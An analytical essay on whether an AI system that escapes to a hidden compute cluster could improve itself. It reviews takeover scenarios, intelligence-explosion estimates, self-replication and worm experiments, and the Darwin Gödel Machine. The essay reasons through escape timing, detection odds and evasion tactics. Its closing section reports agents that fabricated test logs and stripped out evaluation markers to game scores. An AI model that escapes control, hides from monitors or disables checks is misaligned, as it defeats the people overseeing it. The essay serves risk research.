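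Salib's argument also works best if staying the same is safe, which it isn't on a hidden cluster. If the weekly chance of discovery is 5%, a system that pauses for six months to solve alignment has only a 26% chance of staying undetected. It might instead accept a 30% risk that its successor will have different goals. Better monitoring would therefore give a hidden system more reason to take that risk.

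Inside a company, a system's reluctance may hardly matter, because the developer can order the next training run anyway. Nobody gives that order on a hidden cluster, so Salib's argument is stronger there. But nearly all systems would have to hold back, because if even one in a hundred doesn't, it may pull ahead. Salib replies that AI systems may find it easier than people do to cooperate to avoid this kind of race.

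The scenarios treat the problem of aligning a successor very differently. Clippy trains a new model from scratch, and the story doesn't address whether that model will share Clippy's goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to "solve its own alignment problem" before it can safely build Agent-5. Even with 300,000 superhuman researchers for the job, it avoids the hardest part, which is working out what it really values. Instead, it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. It has succeeded by November 2027, a month after the committee's vote.

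Sable takes smaller steps. It influences Galvanic's next training update, rather than retraining itself directly, so that its future versions keep the thoughts it wants them to have. It also holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, because the proof would attract attention. Later it builds versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, that are smarter in one field but limited so that they follow orders. These helpers best illustrate the reply to Salib, because a system that can get dangerous work out of them doesn't first have to build a more capable system that shares its goals.

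### What a scenario can show

A good scenario shows that the steps in an argument don't obviously contradict each other. The writer also has to fill gaps that a short argument can skip. Gwern, for example, had to explain how a billion badly connected devices could train a powerful model, and that explanation depends heavily on a better training method.

*AI 2027* is based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues say that telling the whole story made them notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let others check later who was right. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo got many things wrong but correctly predicted US-style limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. However, the team regards its predictions through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and nearly everything in *AI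 2027* about escape and deception happens in 2027, so accurate early predictions would only weakly support the later ones.

*AI 2027* uses 2027 because its team considered it the most likely single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander asked whether the team expected things to move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and the team kept the earlier date partly because it "would be annoying to change". They also thought that the progress they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, that year of progress would take five years, giving overseers far more time to find a problem. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a range of futures.

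A scenario can't show how likely its events are. Each added detail makes a story less probable, and a story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening as written. Yet readers often find a vivid story easier to believe than a vague one. In the online notes to *Part II* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they picked their setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They also slowed the story down, partly because a faster one would have felt less plausible. Those choices are sensible for explaining an idea, but they make the story's details poor evidence about what will probably happen.

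The best defence of scenarios is that the exact story doesn't need to come true. Five independent routes to the same outcome, each with a 10% chance, would give a 41% chance that at least one happens. As a small example of this flexibility, the basic plot still works in AI in Context's retelling, which drops Sable's unusual way of thinking, its long-term memory and its ability to work as one mind across 200,000 GPUs, and instead lets Sable retrain its own weights.

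Having several possible routes to unmonitored compute makes only that step of a scenario more plausible. A writer can invent a dozen routes, and all of them may still require the system to improve faster than people can find and stop it.

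## How far a hidden system could improve on limited compute

A system on a neglected cluster has a fixed number of chips, at least at first, so it can become more capable only through better software. Software here means everything except the hardware: the model's design, the way it learns, its training data, its instructions and the tools around it. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out how much software improvements alone could advance AI, though they usually have a large developer in mind.

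### A feedback loop on fixed hardware

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson consider what happens once AI systems can do every task in AI research without people, assuming that the amount of hardware stays fixed from then on. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. This process becomes a "software intelligence explosion" if each improvement comes faster than the last, but fizzles out if each takes longer.

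They illustrate this with a toy example. A cluster runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the cluster's efficiency. After two months the cluster can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and the four researchers after that need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even as the number of researchers grows.

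Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third a little over a month. If nothing interfered, progress would become infinite after eight months. But physical limits would slow it at some point, and nobody knows how far above human ability they are.

Eth and Davidson describe the balance with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, because they can run either twice as many copies or correspondingly better ones. The effect on speed follows in four steps:

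1. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of total research, so total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Because the total grows by this factor every time, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. The workforce is also twice as large each time.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and at r = 3 it takes 0.63 times as long, so progress speeds up in both cases. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

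Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of progress at the time they wrote, including hardware growth. A system already close to lethal capability might need only a few doublings, so an r below 1 would not make it safe to ignore.

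### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 |
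| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but Epoch measured effort by counting how many researchers published papers, without accounting for how good they were. The last figure is much rougher. Eth and Davidson got it by dividing a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American computing jobs and degrees.

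They then adjust these figures twice. Most of the estimates cover only the efficiency of one kind of algorithm, and leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. Each omission might double r, so their best guess rises to between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had increasing computing power for experiments, and some of the new methods may have worked only at the larger scale. With hardware fixed, their best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%, though they are hesitant to give a figure at all.

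Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 30% less time at the top, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. A hidden system is probably nearer the lower end, because Eth and Davidson expect r to be lower if progress depends on large experiments, and a small cluster can't run many of those.

### A cluster with 1% of the compute

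The value of r determines how the pace of improvement changes, but a hidden system's bigger problem may be its starting pace. Suppose a developer doubles the efficiency of its software every six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate for language models in recent years. A copy of its best system then escapes to a cluster with 1% of the developer's compute. If progress is proportional to compute, the copy starts 100 times slower than the developer, and its first doubling takes 50 years. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, the copy starts 10 times slower, and its first doubling takes five years.

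The square root is a simple way to allow for duplicated work. A hundred researchers don't make a hundred times as much progress as one, because they repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. A small cluster wastes less effort this way, so it makes more progress than its size suggests.

A higher r shortens the wait for both the developer and the copy, but the copy still takes 100 times as long, or 10 times as long in the square-root version. With r at 1.2 and progress proportional to compute, the developer completes ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, in about three years, and the copy takes about 314. In the square-root version, the developer takes about four years and the copy about 39. Duplicated work also weakens the acceleration in that version, so each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last instead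 of 0.89.

These figures depend on how long the developer's first doubling takes. A doubling took six months with human researchers, and Eth and Davidson think automated research could reduce that to a month or two. If the developer's first doubling takes one month, the copy's takes either more than eight years or ten months. Ten months is short enough to worry about. The copy has about an 11% chance of going undetected that long if operators have a 5% chance of finding it each week, and about a 65% chance if they have a 1% chance each week.

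The illustration leaves out several things that would help the copy. It might get more chips. With 10% of the developer's compute, it would start only 10 times slower than the developer, or about three times slower in the square-root version. It could read published research or steal the developer's newer methods instead of rediscovering them. It also has no customers to serve, so it could spend all its compute on research. If the developer spends a quarter of its compute on research, a copy with 1% of the developer's compute would have 4% of the developer's research compute.

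Other omissions make improvement harder for a hidden system. It may not be able to use every chip all day without being noticed. The first automated researchers may also be very inefficient. Eth and Davidson consider that these researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. At that rate, the 4,000 copies that Karnofsky's figures allow on a neglected cluster of 1,000 chips would do the work of one or two experts.

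The illustration also has no endpoint, because nobody knows how many doublings it would take for a system that can hide on a cluster to become one that can kill everyone.

### Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

A hidden system might have good ideas for AI research but too few chips to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace research compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ), which describes how much a company shifts from one input to the other as their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back progress.

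The value of σ determines whether r matters. If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires r above 1, as already described. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps useful research effort, and progress can explode only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any automation.

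They analysed 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, in two ways. In the first analysis, they counted raw compute and estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour can replace compute fairly easily. In the second, they counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest current models a company could run, because bigger models may need bigger tests. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments produces no progress.

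The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the scale of the largest models became more expensive. Companies used more compute per employee, which looks like substitution. But they also paid for the large experiments, even though the models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company split its compute, which suggested that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but relies on raw compute as the measure. If that were the right measure, adjusting for the size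 of the training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. Both estimates also come from companies with human staff and fast-growing clusters, conditions very different from thousands of AI researchers sharing a few hundred chips.

To see what the second estimate would mean for a hidden system, suppose an experiment needs a thousandth of the compute of a full training run to be informative. A developer with research compute equal to a third of a full training run could do 333 of these experiments, while a hidden system with 1% of the developer's research compute could do three. If experiments with a hundred-thousandth of a full run's compute were also informative, the hidden system could do 333 instead of three.

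There is some evidence that developers can already use small models to predict how much larger ones will turn out. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson expect abundant AI labour to get more out of each experiment by catching mistakes beforehand, choosing the most promising tests and stopping a run once the answer is clear. Research could also shift to work that needs little compute, such as improving the instructions and tools for an existing model. But Eth and Davidson think relying on these workarounds might slow progress a great deal.

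More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five inputs that could run short: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. A hidden system could be short of all five at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only when AI can replace human researchers, and leaves shortages of experimental and training compute to future research.

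That October model does suggest another obstacle for a hidden system. It treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one task only partly makes up for neglecting another. Better software can help by letting AI researchers run on less compute or by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. A company has human staff to do the remaining tasks, but a hidden cluster does not, so a system that excels at 95% of the job may get stuck on the rest however many copies it runs.

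### Falling behind the developer

In a 2023 post that *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration* quotes at length, Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's main alignment team, argued that an escaped model would most likely fail to compete at building better language models, and that its abilities would "become stale over time". To compete, it would need many GPUs and world-class skill in machine learning. Any model that skilled could also improve itself under its original developer, which has far more chips. Leike considered whether an escaped model might retrain itself to be smarter, but thought it was unclear how. The model would also face the same unsolved alignment problem that Salib later described.

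He expected something less ambitious. The model might earn enough to pay its own cloud bills, perhaps through crime. Criminals might steal it, or it might sabotage attempts to regulate rogue AI. He thought this could do a lot of damage but would not necessarily be catastrophic.

The 1% illustration supports Leike's argument, which is about relative influence, but the fourth link in Yudkowsky's suggestion is about reaching a particular level of ability. Which of these matters depends on the danger. Falling behind is close to defeat for a system that has to outfight a world full of better AI systems, but if it only needs to learn to make something that no defence can stop, it can get there years after the leading developers and still kill everyone. Leike also thought an escape probably couldn't be undone, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. A copy that is harmless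 today could therefore remain a risk until defences can cope with it.

His argument has two further weak points. First, it assumes that the developer keeps improving its models, which he said would require good enough alignment techniques. If every leading developer paused because it didn't trust its own systems, an escaped copy would no longer fall behind. If they only slowed down, the illustration implies they would have to do so by a factor of 10 or 100 before the copy kept pace. Second, Leike noted that tighter security makes escape harder, so the models that do escape will be more capable. Escaped models may then be rare but, on average, close to the frontier, with much less improving left to do.

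### Improving without giant training runs

A training run that takes a developer two months would take nearly 17 years on 1% of the chips. Eth and Davidson treat training time as a separate obstacle even for a developer, but one it may be able to overcome by using some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the time between the first fully automated AI research and superhuman AI one to three times as long.

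In Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, says that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. He estimates that Mythos 5, a leading Anthropic model in 2026, took a little over 1,000 times as many. A small cluster of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could repeat the GPT-3 run in about nine days but would need at least 24 years to repeat the Mythos 5 run.

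Better methods narrow this gap. Greenblatt thinks GPT-3's compute would now be enough to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, roughly as good as the best model of three years earlier. A hidden system on 1,000 chips could therefore train a useful assistant in just over a week, if it knew the methods and had the data. It couldn't train a model as capable as itself from scratch, let alone a more capable successor.

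His estimate also suggests that the six-month doubling time may be too short. Thirteen doublings in the six and a half years after GPT-3 would have made training about 8,000 times more efficient, and GPT-3's compute would now be enough to match Mythos 5. Either efficiency has doubled more slowly, or many of the gains appear only in larger models. Both possibilities would limit how far a hidden system could improve.

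Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently smart AI systems won't need giant training runs to improve. When an interviewer objected in the spring of 2023 that improvement depends on such runs, he replied that at some point AI systems become better than people at making AI systems, and that rapid self-improvement definitely starts by then and could start earlier. He also pointed out that AI would keep getting more capable under a strict legal limit on compute, because better algorithms get more out of every operation. But he gave no estimate of how smart a system would have to be. Asked how long AI would stay near human level, he shrugged and conceded that it had already stayed there longer than he had pictured.

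The efficiency of human learning is one reason to take his view seriously. Eth and Davidson put the brain's processing at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. The largest training runs in 2025 used nearly 100 times as many. If a system could learn as efficiently as a person, 1,000 chips could train it to the level of an educated adult in about a month. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves out the long evolutionary search that shaped the newborn brain.

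In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends something close to the older picture in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. He argues from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a very different and far more powerful way of learning that nobody has discovered yet. He guesses that a human-level system of this kind could run on a single gaming GPU, and that one GPU might even be enough to train it from scratch.

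If he is right, most of the arithmetic above is irrelevant. An ordinary computer would be enough for a hidden system, so it wouldn't need a neglected cluster, and clever theory would matter more than large experiments. Clippy's training method in Gwern's story is a breakthrough of this kind.

People have objected to nearly every step of this argument. The brain's design may be more complicated than it looks, or work too differently from a computer to be a useful guide. Several quite different designs for language models perform about equally well, which suggests that scale has mattered more than clever design, though it could also mean that they all share the same flaw. If such a valuable method exists, it's odd that nobody has found it. Byrnes admits that this is unusual, but gives examples of inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. Half-finished versions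 of the method would probably be useful too, so the rest of the field might notice it and catch up.

The idea remains a minority view, and recent progress has come mostly from large models trained at great expense. In the 2026 *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes calls reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that interests him most, "kind of a forgotten backwater", though he expects and fears that it will grow. His argument shows that nobody can rule out a low-compute route to very capable AI, but not that a system on a neglected cluster would find that route before everyone else did.

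The most realistic options for a hidden system in the near future are better tools and modest retraining, which fall between a new kind of AI and a giant training run. How much they would improve the system is uncertain, because developers use the same techniques on the same models, so a hidden copy would start with many of the easy gains already made.

### Greenblatt's forecasts for automated research

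Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects AI to be able to do all AI research by itself around 2030 or 2031. His median estimate is that one year would then bring four or five years of progress at the recent pace. He expects AI to beat people at every job, including jobs it has to learn as it goes, around 2033, but if AI research does become fully automated, he expects this to follow within about a year.

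He has several reasons for thinking that AI will be especially good at AI research. Developers can set a model thousands of small research problems, such as training a tiny model as quickly as possible on eight chips, and check the results automatically. Someone trying to make training twice as fast can also see when they are halfway there, whereas in mathematics it's often hard to tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Separate improvements also tend to add up without interfering with each other.

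The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this would be enough. He argued that models have improved so much at coding largely because companies pay experts to create examples and exercises for them. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on such data, and that better knowledge of which exercises to build has mattered more than hiring more experts. Patel answered that oil is also a small share of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. If Patel is right, a hidden system would be short of expert-made data as well as compute, because it would struggle to hire thousands of experts discreetly.

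Patel also asked why models that reason step by step arrived only after companies had enormous amounts of compute, if good ideas were all that was missing. Greenblatt thought people could probably have got interesting results with GPT-3, but only by getting a great many technical details right. Plenty of compute lets researchers try more things and recover from more mistakes. A system on a small cluster would have to get those details right in far fewer attempts.

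Greenblatt thinks decisions about large experiments are the part of AI research most likely to be hard for AI, because nobody gets much practice at them. He thinks developers can partly avoid this problem by working with smaller models, and already do to some extent. He argues that companies have kept their models smaller than many people expected partly because this lets them try new ideas more often. This should make a small cluster somewhat more useful than its size suggests.

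His forecasts are for AI research at a developer using all of its chips. By the scaling in the 1% illustration, a copy that escaped on the first day of that extraordinary year would make about as much progress by the end of it as the developer made in the first four days, or the first five weeks in the square-root version, whereas a copy that escaped on the last day would take nearly the whole year's progress with it. A system therefore has one more reason to let its developer improve it before it tries to escape.

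## Controlled tests of copying and self-modification

Researchers test whether an AI system can copy itself or improve its own software by putting it on a sealed network, telling it to try, and counting how often it succeeds. These tests mainly address the first link in Yudkowsky's suggestion, access to compute, and the least demanding form of the third, self-improvement. They offer little evidence on the second link, because in most of them nobody is guarding the machines and the model has no reason to falsify records.

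### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, published RepliBench in April 2025. It splits copying into four abilities and tests each separately:

- obtaining compute, including the money to pay for it
- obtaining the model's weights
- getting a copy to run on new machines
- keeping that copy running

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 families of tasks, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying compute from a cloud company.

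A model that succeeds on 7% of single tries has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Success within ten tries is a sensible measure for a system that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the ability of a system that gets caught the first time it fails.

The UK AI Security Institute has since tracked scores on 11 of the 20 tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five best models were strongest at obtaining compute and money, but they struggled to get a copy running on that compute and to keep their access to it.

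The institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several actions in a row without being detected. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps completes all four only 13% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, it completes all four 66% of the time. The chance of completing the whole task can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, and separate scores for each step may not show this.

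No model in the institute's tests tried to copy itself spontaneously.

### Copying from start to finish

In an earlier experiment from 2025, which Air and colleagues cite, researchers tested copying as one continuous task but gave the model direct access to the target machine. The model, which had 32 billion weights, copied itself in 70% of runs.

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research removed that head start in more than 1,000 runs, published in May 2026. They told an agent (a model with software that lets it act on a computer) to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The second machine ran a web application that the researchers had built with one weakness that was fairly easy to exploit and no further defences. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

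The researchers tested two groups of models. The Qwen models copied their own weights, which their developer publishes. The Claude and GPT models could not copy theirs because they run only on machines that their developers control, so the researchers had them install a copy of the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
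| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
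| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The samples are small, but the change across the Claude models is too large to be due to chance. The 95% range is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

Nearly all of that improvement came in the second half of the job, setting up the copy. Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of its 36 runs and got a copy working in 29. The institute's best models had also struggled with this stage in 2025. One family of models largely overcame that weakness in nine months, at least against easy targets.

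Refusals were unreliable protection. The largest Qwen model refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second, and 78% of the time on the third and its alternative. A developer relying on refusals would need to know in advance which of these targets the model would face.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. The largest Qwen model succeeded on a second target in 9% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and on a third in 6%. With one attempt at each of the three steps, a chain would therefore finish about once in 1,000 tries. But in one demonstration, the 27-billion-weight Qwen model completed three such steps, across four rented machines on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it a single instruction and did not intervene until they ended the experiment.

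### Which models could copy themselves outside a test

The result applies most directly to open-weight models, because nobody has to steal their weights. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two high-end chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller ones need only one chip.

The test left out the hardest step for a leading closed model, which is obtaining its own weights. Air and colleagues write that a rogue frontier system would first have to take its weights out of the company or recreate them, and that running the most capable models may need specialised equipment and substantially more hardware. They don't regard these barriers as fixed, since smaller models are improving quickly.

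The models that could escape most easily, those with open weights, are also the furthest behind. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. An open-weight copy on a neglected cluster starts with that disadvantage, on top of the shortage of chips described earlier. A closed model has less improving to do but must first get past its developer's security.

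Both may have difficulty finding machines to run on. The researchers told each agent which machine to attack. In the real world, an agent would have to find a server that was reachable, badly defended and equipped with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main obstacle. Speed is less of an obstacle, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes and they cite 10 days as a typical company's detection time. If each copy made another every hour, one copy would become 1,024 in ten hours, but this would require more than a thousand suitable servers. A thousand scattered servers would also be a poor substitute for one cluster because the connections between them would be slow, as they were for Clippy in Gwern's story.

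### Worms and household devices

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm (malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next) that uses an open-weight model to decide how to attack each machine. They released it on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and smart devices, on which they had deliberately left common security flaws.

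In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62% of the network, and produced up to seven generations of copies. This is stronger evidence than copying to a single easy target, because the machines differed and the worm kept spreading for a week. But the researchers built it to spread, so its behaviour doesn't show that a model would choose to. They also gave it no way to hide its activity, and many of the machines it reached were too weak to run the model themselves.

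Anthropic later tested much cheaper hardware. On 12 October 2026 it warned that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto inexpensive internet-connected devices. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in the company's simplified tests, which left out some security steps. According to Reuters, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could also replicate but struggled to complete every step.

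The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) recounts critics' objections that the experiments were too simple and did not show self-replication, because the model directing the process ran elsewhere. That dependence matters because the copy stops working when somebody switches that model off. In another Anthropic experiment, however, a small model ran across 15 cheap Android TV boxes.

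If a model could run entirely on such devices, it would be hard to remove, as Leike feared, but it would have very little compute to improve itself with. By the estimates in the previous section, it would fall far behind the leading developers unless it used a very efficient new way of learning, like the one Byrnes expects.

### Copies and successors

Exact copies of a model add labour, which may speed up research, but each copy has only the original's abilities. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) compares exact copying with a more ambitious alternative, in which a model trains a successor from scratch.

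Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights and is one of the smallest language models in general use. Its developer trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb given earlier. A small group, or a small model on its own, would have neither the data nor that much compute. So Hintze had the model produce text and trained a new network of the same design on that text until its predictions resembled the parent's.

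After two billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing on a set of standard tests. That took about two days on one data-centre chip, or three on a gaming card. Hintze extends the trend to 100 billion tokens and estimates that the child would level off at about 41%, although the data fit a continued rise equally well. The child lost most on text unlike its parent's usual writing. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, and concludes that large models cannot feasibly reproduce this way for now.

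This makes a successor trained only on a hidden system's own output look unpromising, but the experiment used a very small model and very little compute, and the child had no other source of information. A system on a real cluster could add published data, or check its own answers to mathematics and programming problems and train on the correct ones. It could also copy its existing weights and adjust the copy with modest retraining, which Hintze discusses but did not test. That would preserve what the model already knows, and it is the more plausible way for a hidden system to change its weights.

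Hintze also expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, because storing and running it takes so much hardware. That may be too optimistic for a busy cluster, where large files and heavy chip use are normal.

### An agent that rewrote its own software

A system can also become more capable without changing its weights. The clearest controlled test of this is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built to rewrite its own code. The name refers to a theoretical machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change instead.

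They started with a simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. Its underlying model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The experiment then repeated a cycle 80 times:

1. The program picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent's test logs go to a model, which proposes a new feature.
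3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive matters because some changes improve results only later. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents. A program that kept only the latest version would have had to build on that version even when it was worse than the one before.

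The agents' scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools. They had also made several attempts at a problem and picked the best, and used the history of earlier attempts.

The Polyglot score also depended on which tasks were included. It rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the researchers used during the experiment, but the best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks selects for luck as well as ability, so a system that improves itself without monitoring could overestimate its own progress.

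In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes. Scores improved at first but soon levelled off. This is direct evidence of the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe, but 80 rounds of changes to one small program can't establish whether the loop would speed up or die out.

### Better software and a better model

The gains carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved agent scored 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they scored 23% and 33%. A hidden system could therefore improve its tools once and keep the benefit if it later obtained a better model.

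The same figures suggest that better software helps less when a system already has good tools. The original agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older model, so its crude tools were probably wasting much of the newer model's ability, which better software recovered. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best software around a model raised SWE-bench success by almost 40% in late 2024, but that this advantage had been shrinking in its most recent tests. It could not tell whether the trend would last.

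Rewriting software doesn't require a training run, but it still takes compute. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model fees. Most of the work was running the model many times to test each new agent, which suits a modest cluster far better than training a stronger model does. Zhang and colleagues thought an agent might eventually rewrite its own training program, but they left that for later because of the compute required and the added complexity.

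They also kept the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed. Some other projects have fewer of these limits. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. These are larger changes to the software around the model, but they still fall well short of producing a stronger model.

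### A record of tests that never ran

During the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent produced a log showing that it had run tests on its code and that they had all passed. It had never run them. The log then became part of the information the agent was working from, so it went on to treat its changes as tested, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* recounts. (Sakana AI is a company that took part in the research.)

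This record is plainly false, but it is weak evidence of deception. The agent itself was the first to be misled by it, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a hallucination, a confident invention of the kind language models often produce. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to write imaginary commands and results when it had a very long history to read.

The researchers then tried to use the system to fix the problem. They scored new agents on whether they avoided inventing results, using hidden checks that depended on special markers in the logs. One agent actually invented fewer results and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two rounds of changes by removing the markers, which the researchers had explicitly told it not to change.

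The second case is closer to what Yudkowsky described, because the agent disabled a check that people relied on, and its record then looked better than its behaviour. This can happen without a plan to deceive, because selecting agents for high scores can favour those that damage the scoring, however the change arose.

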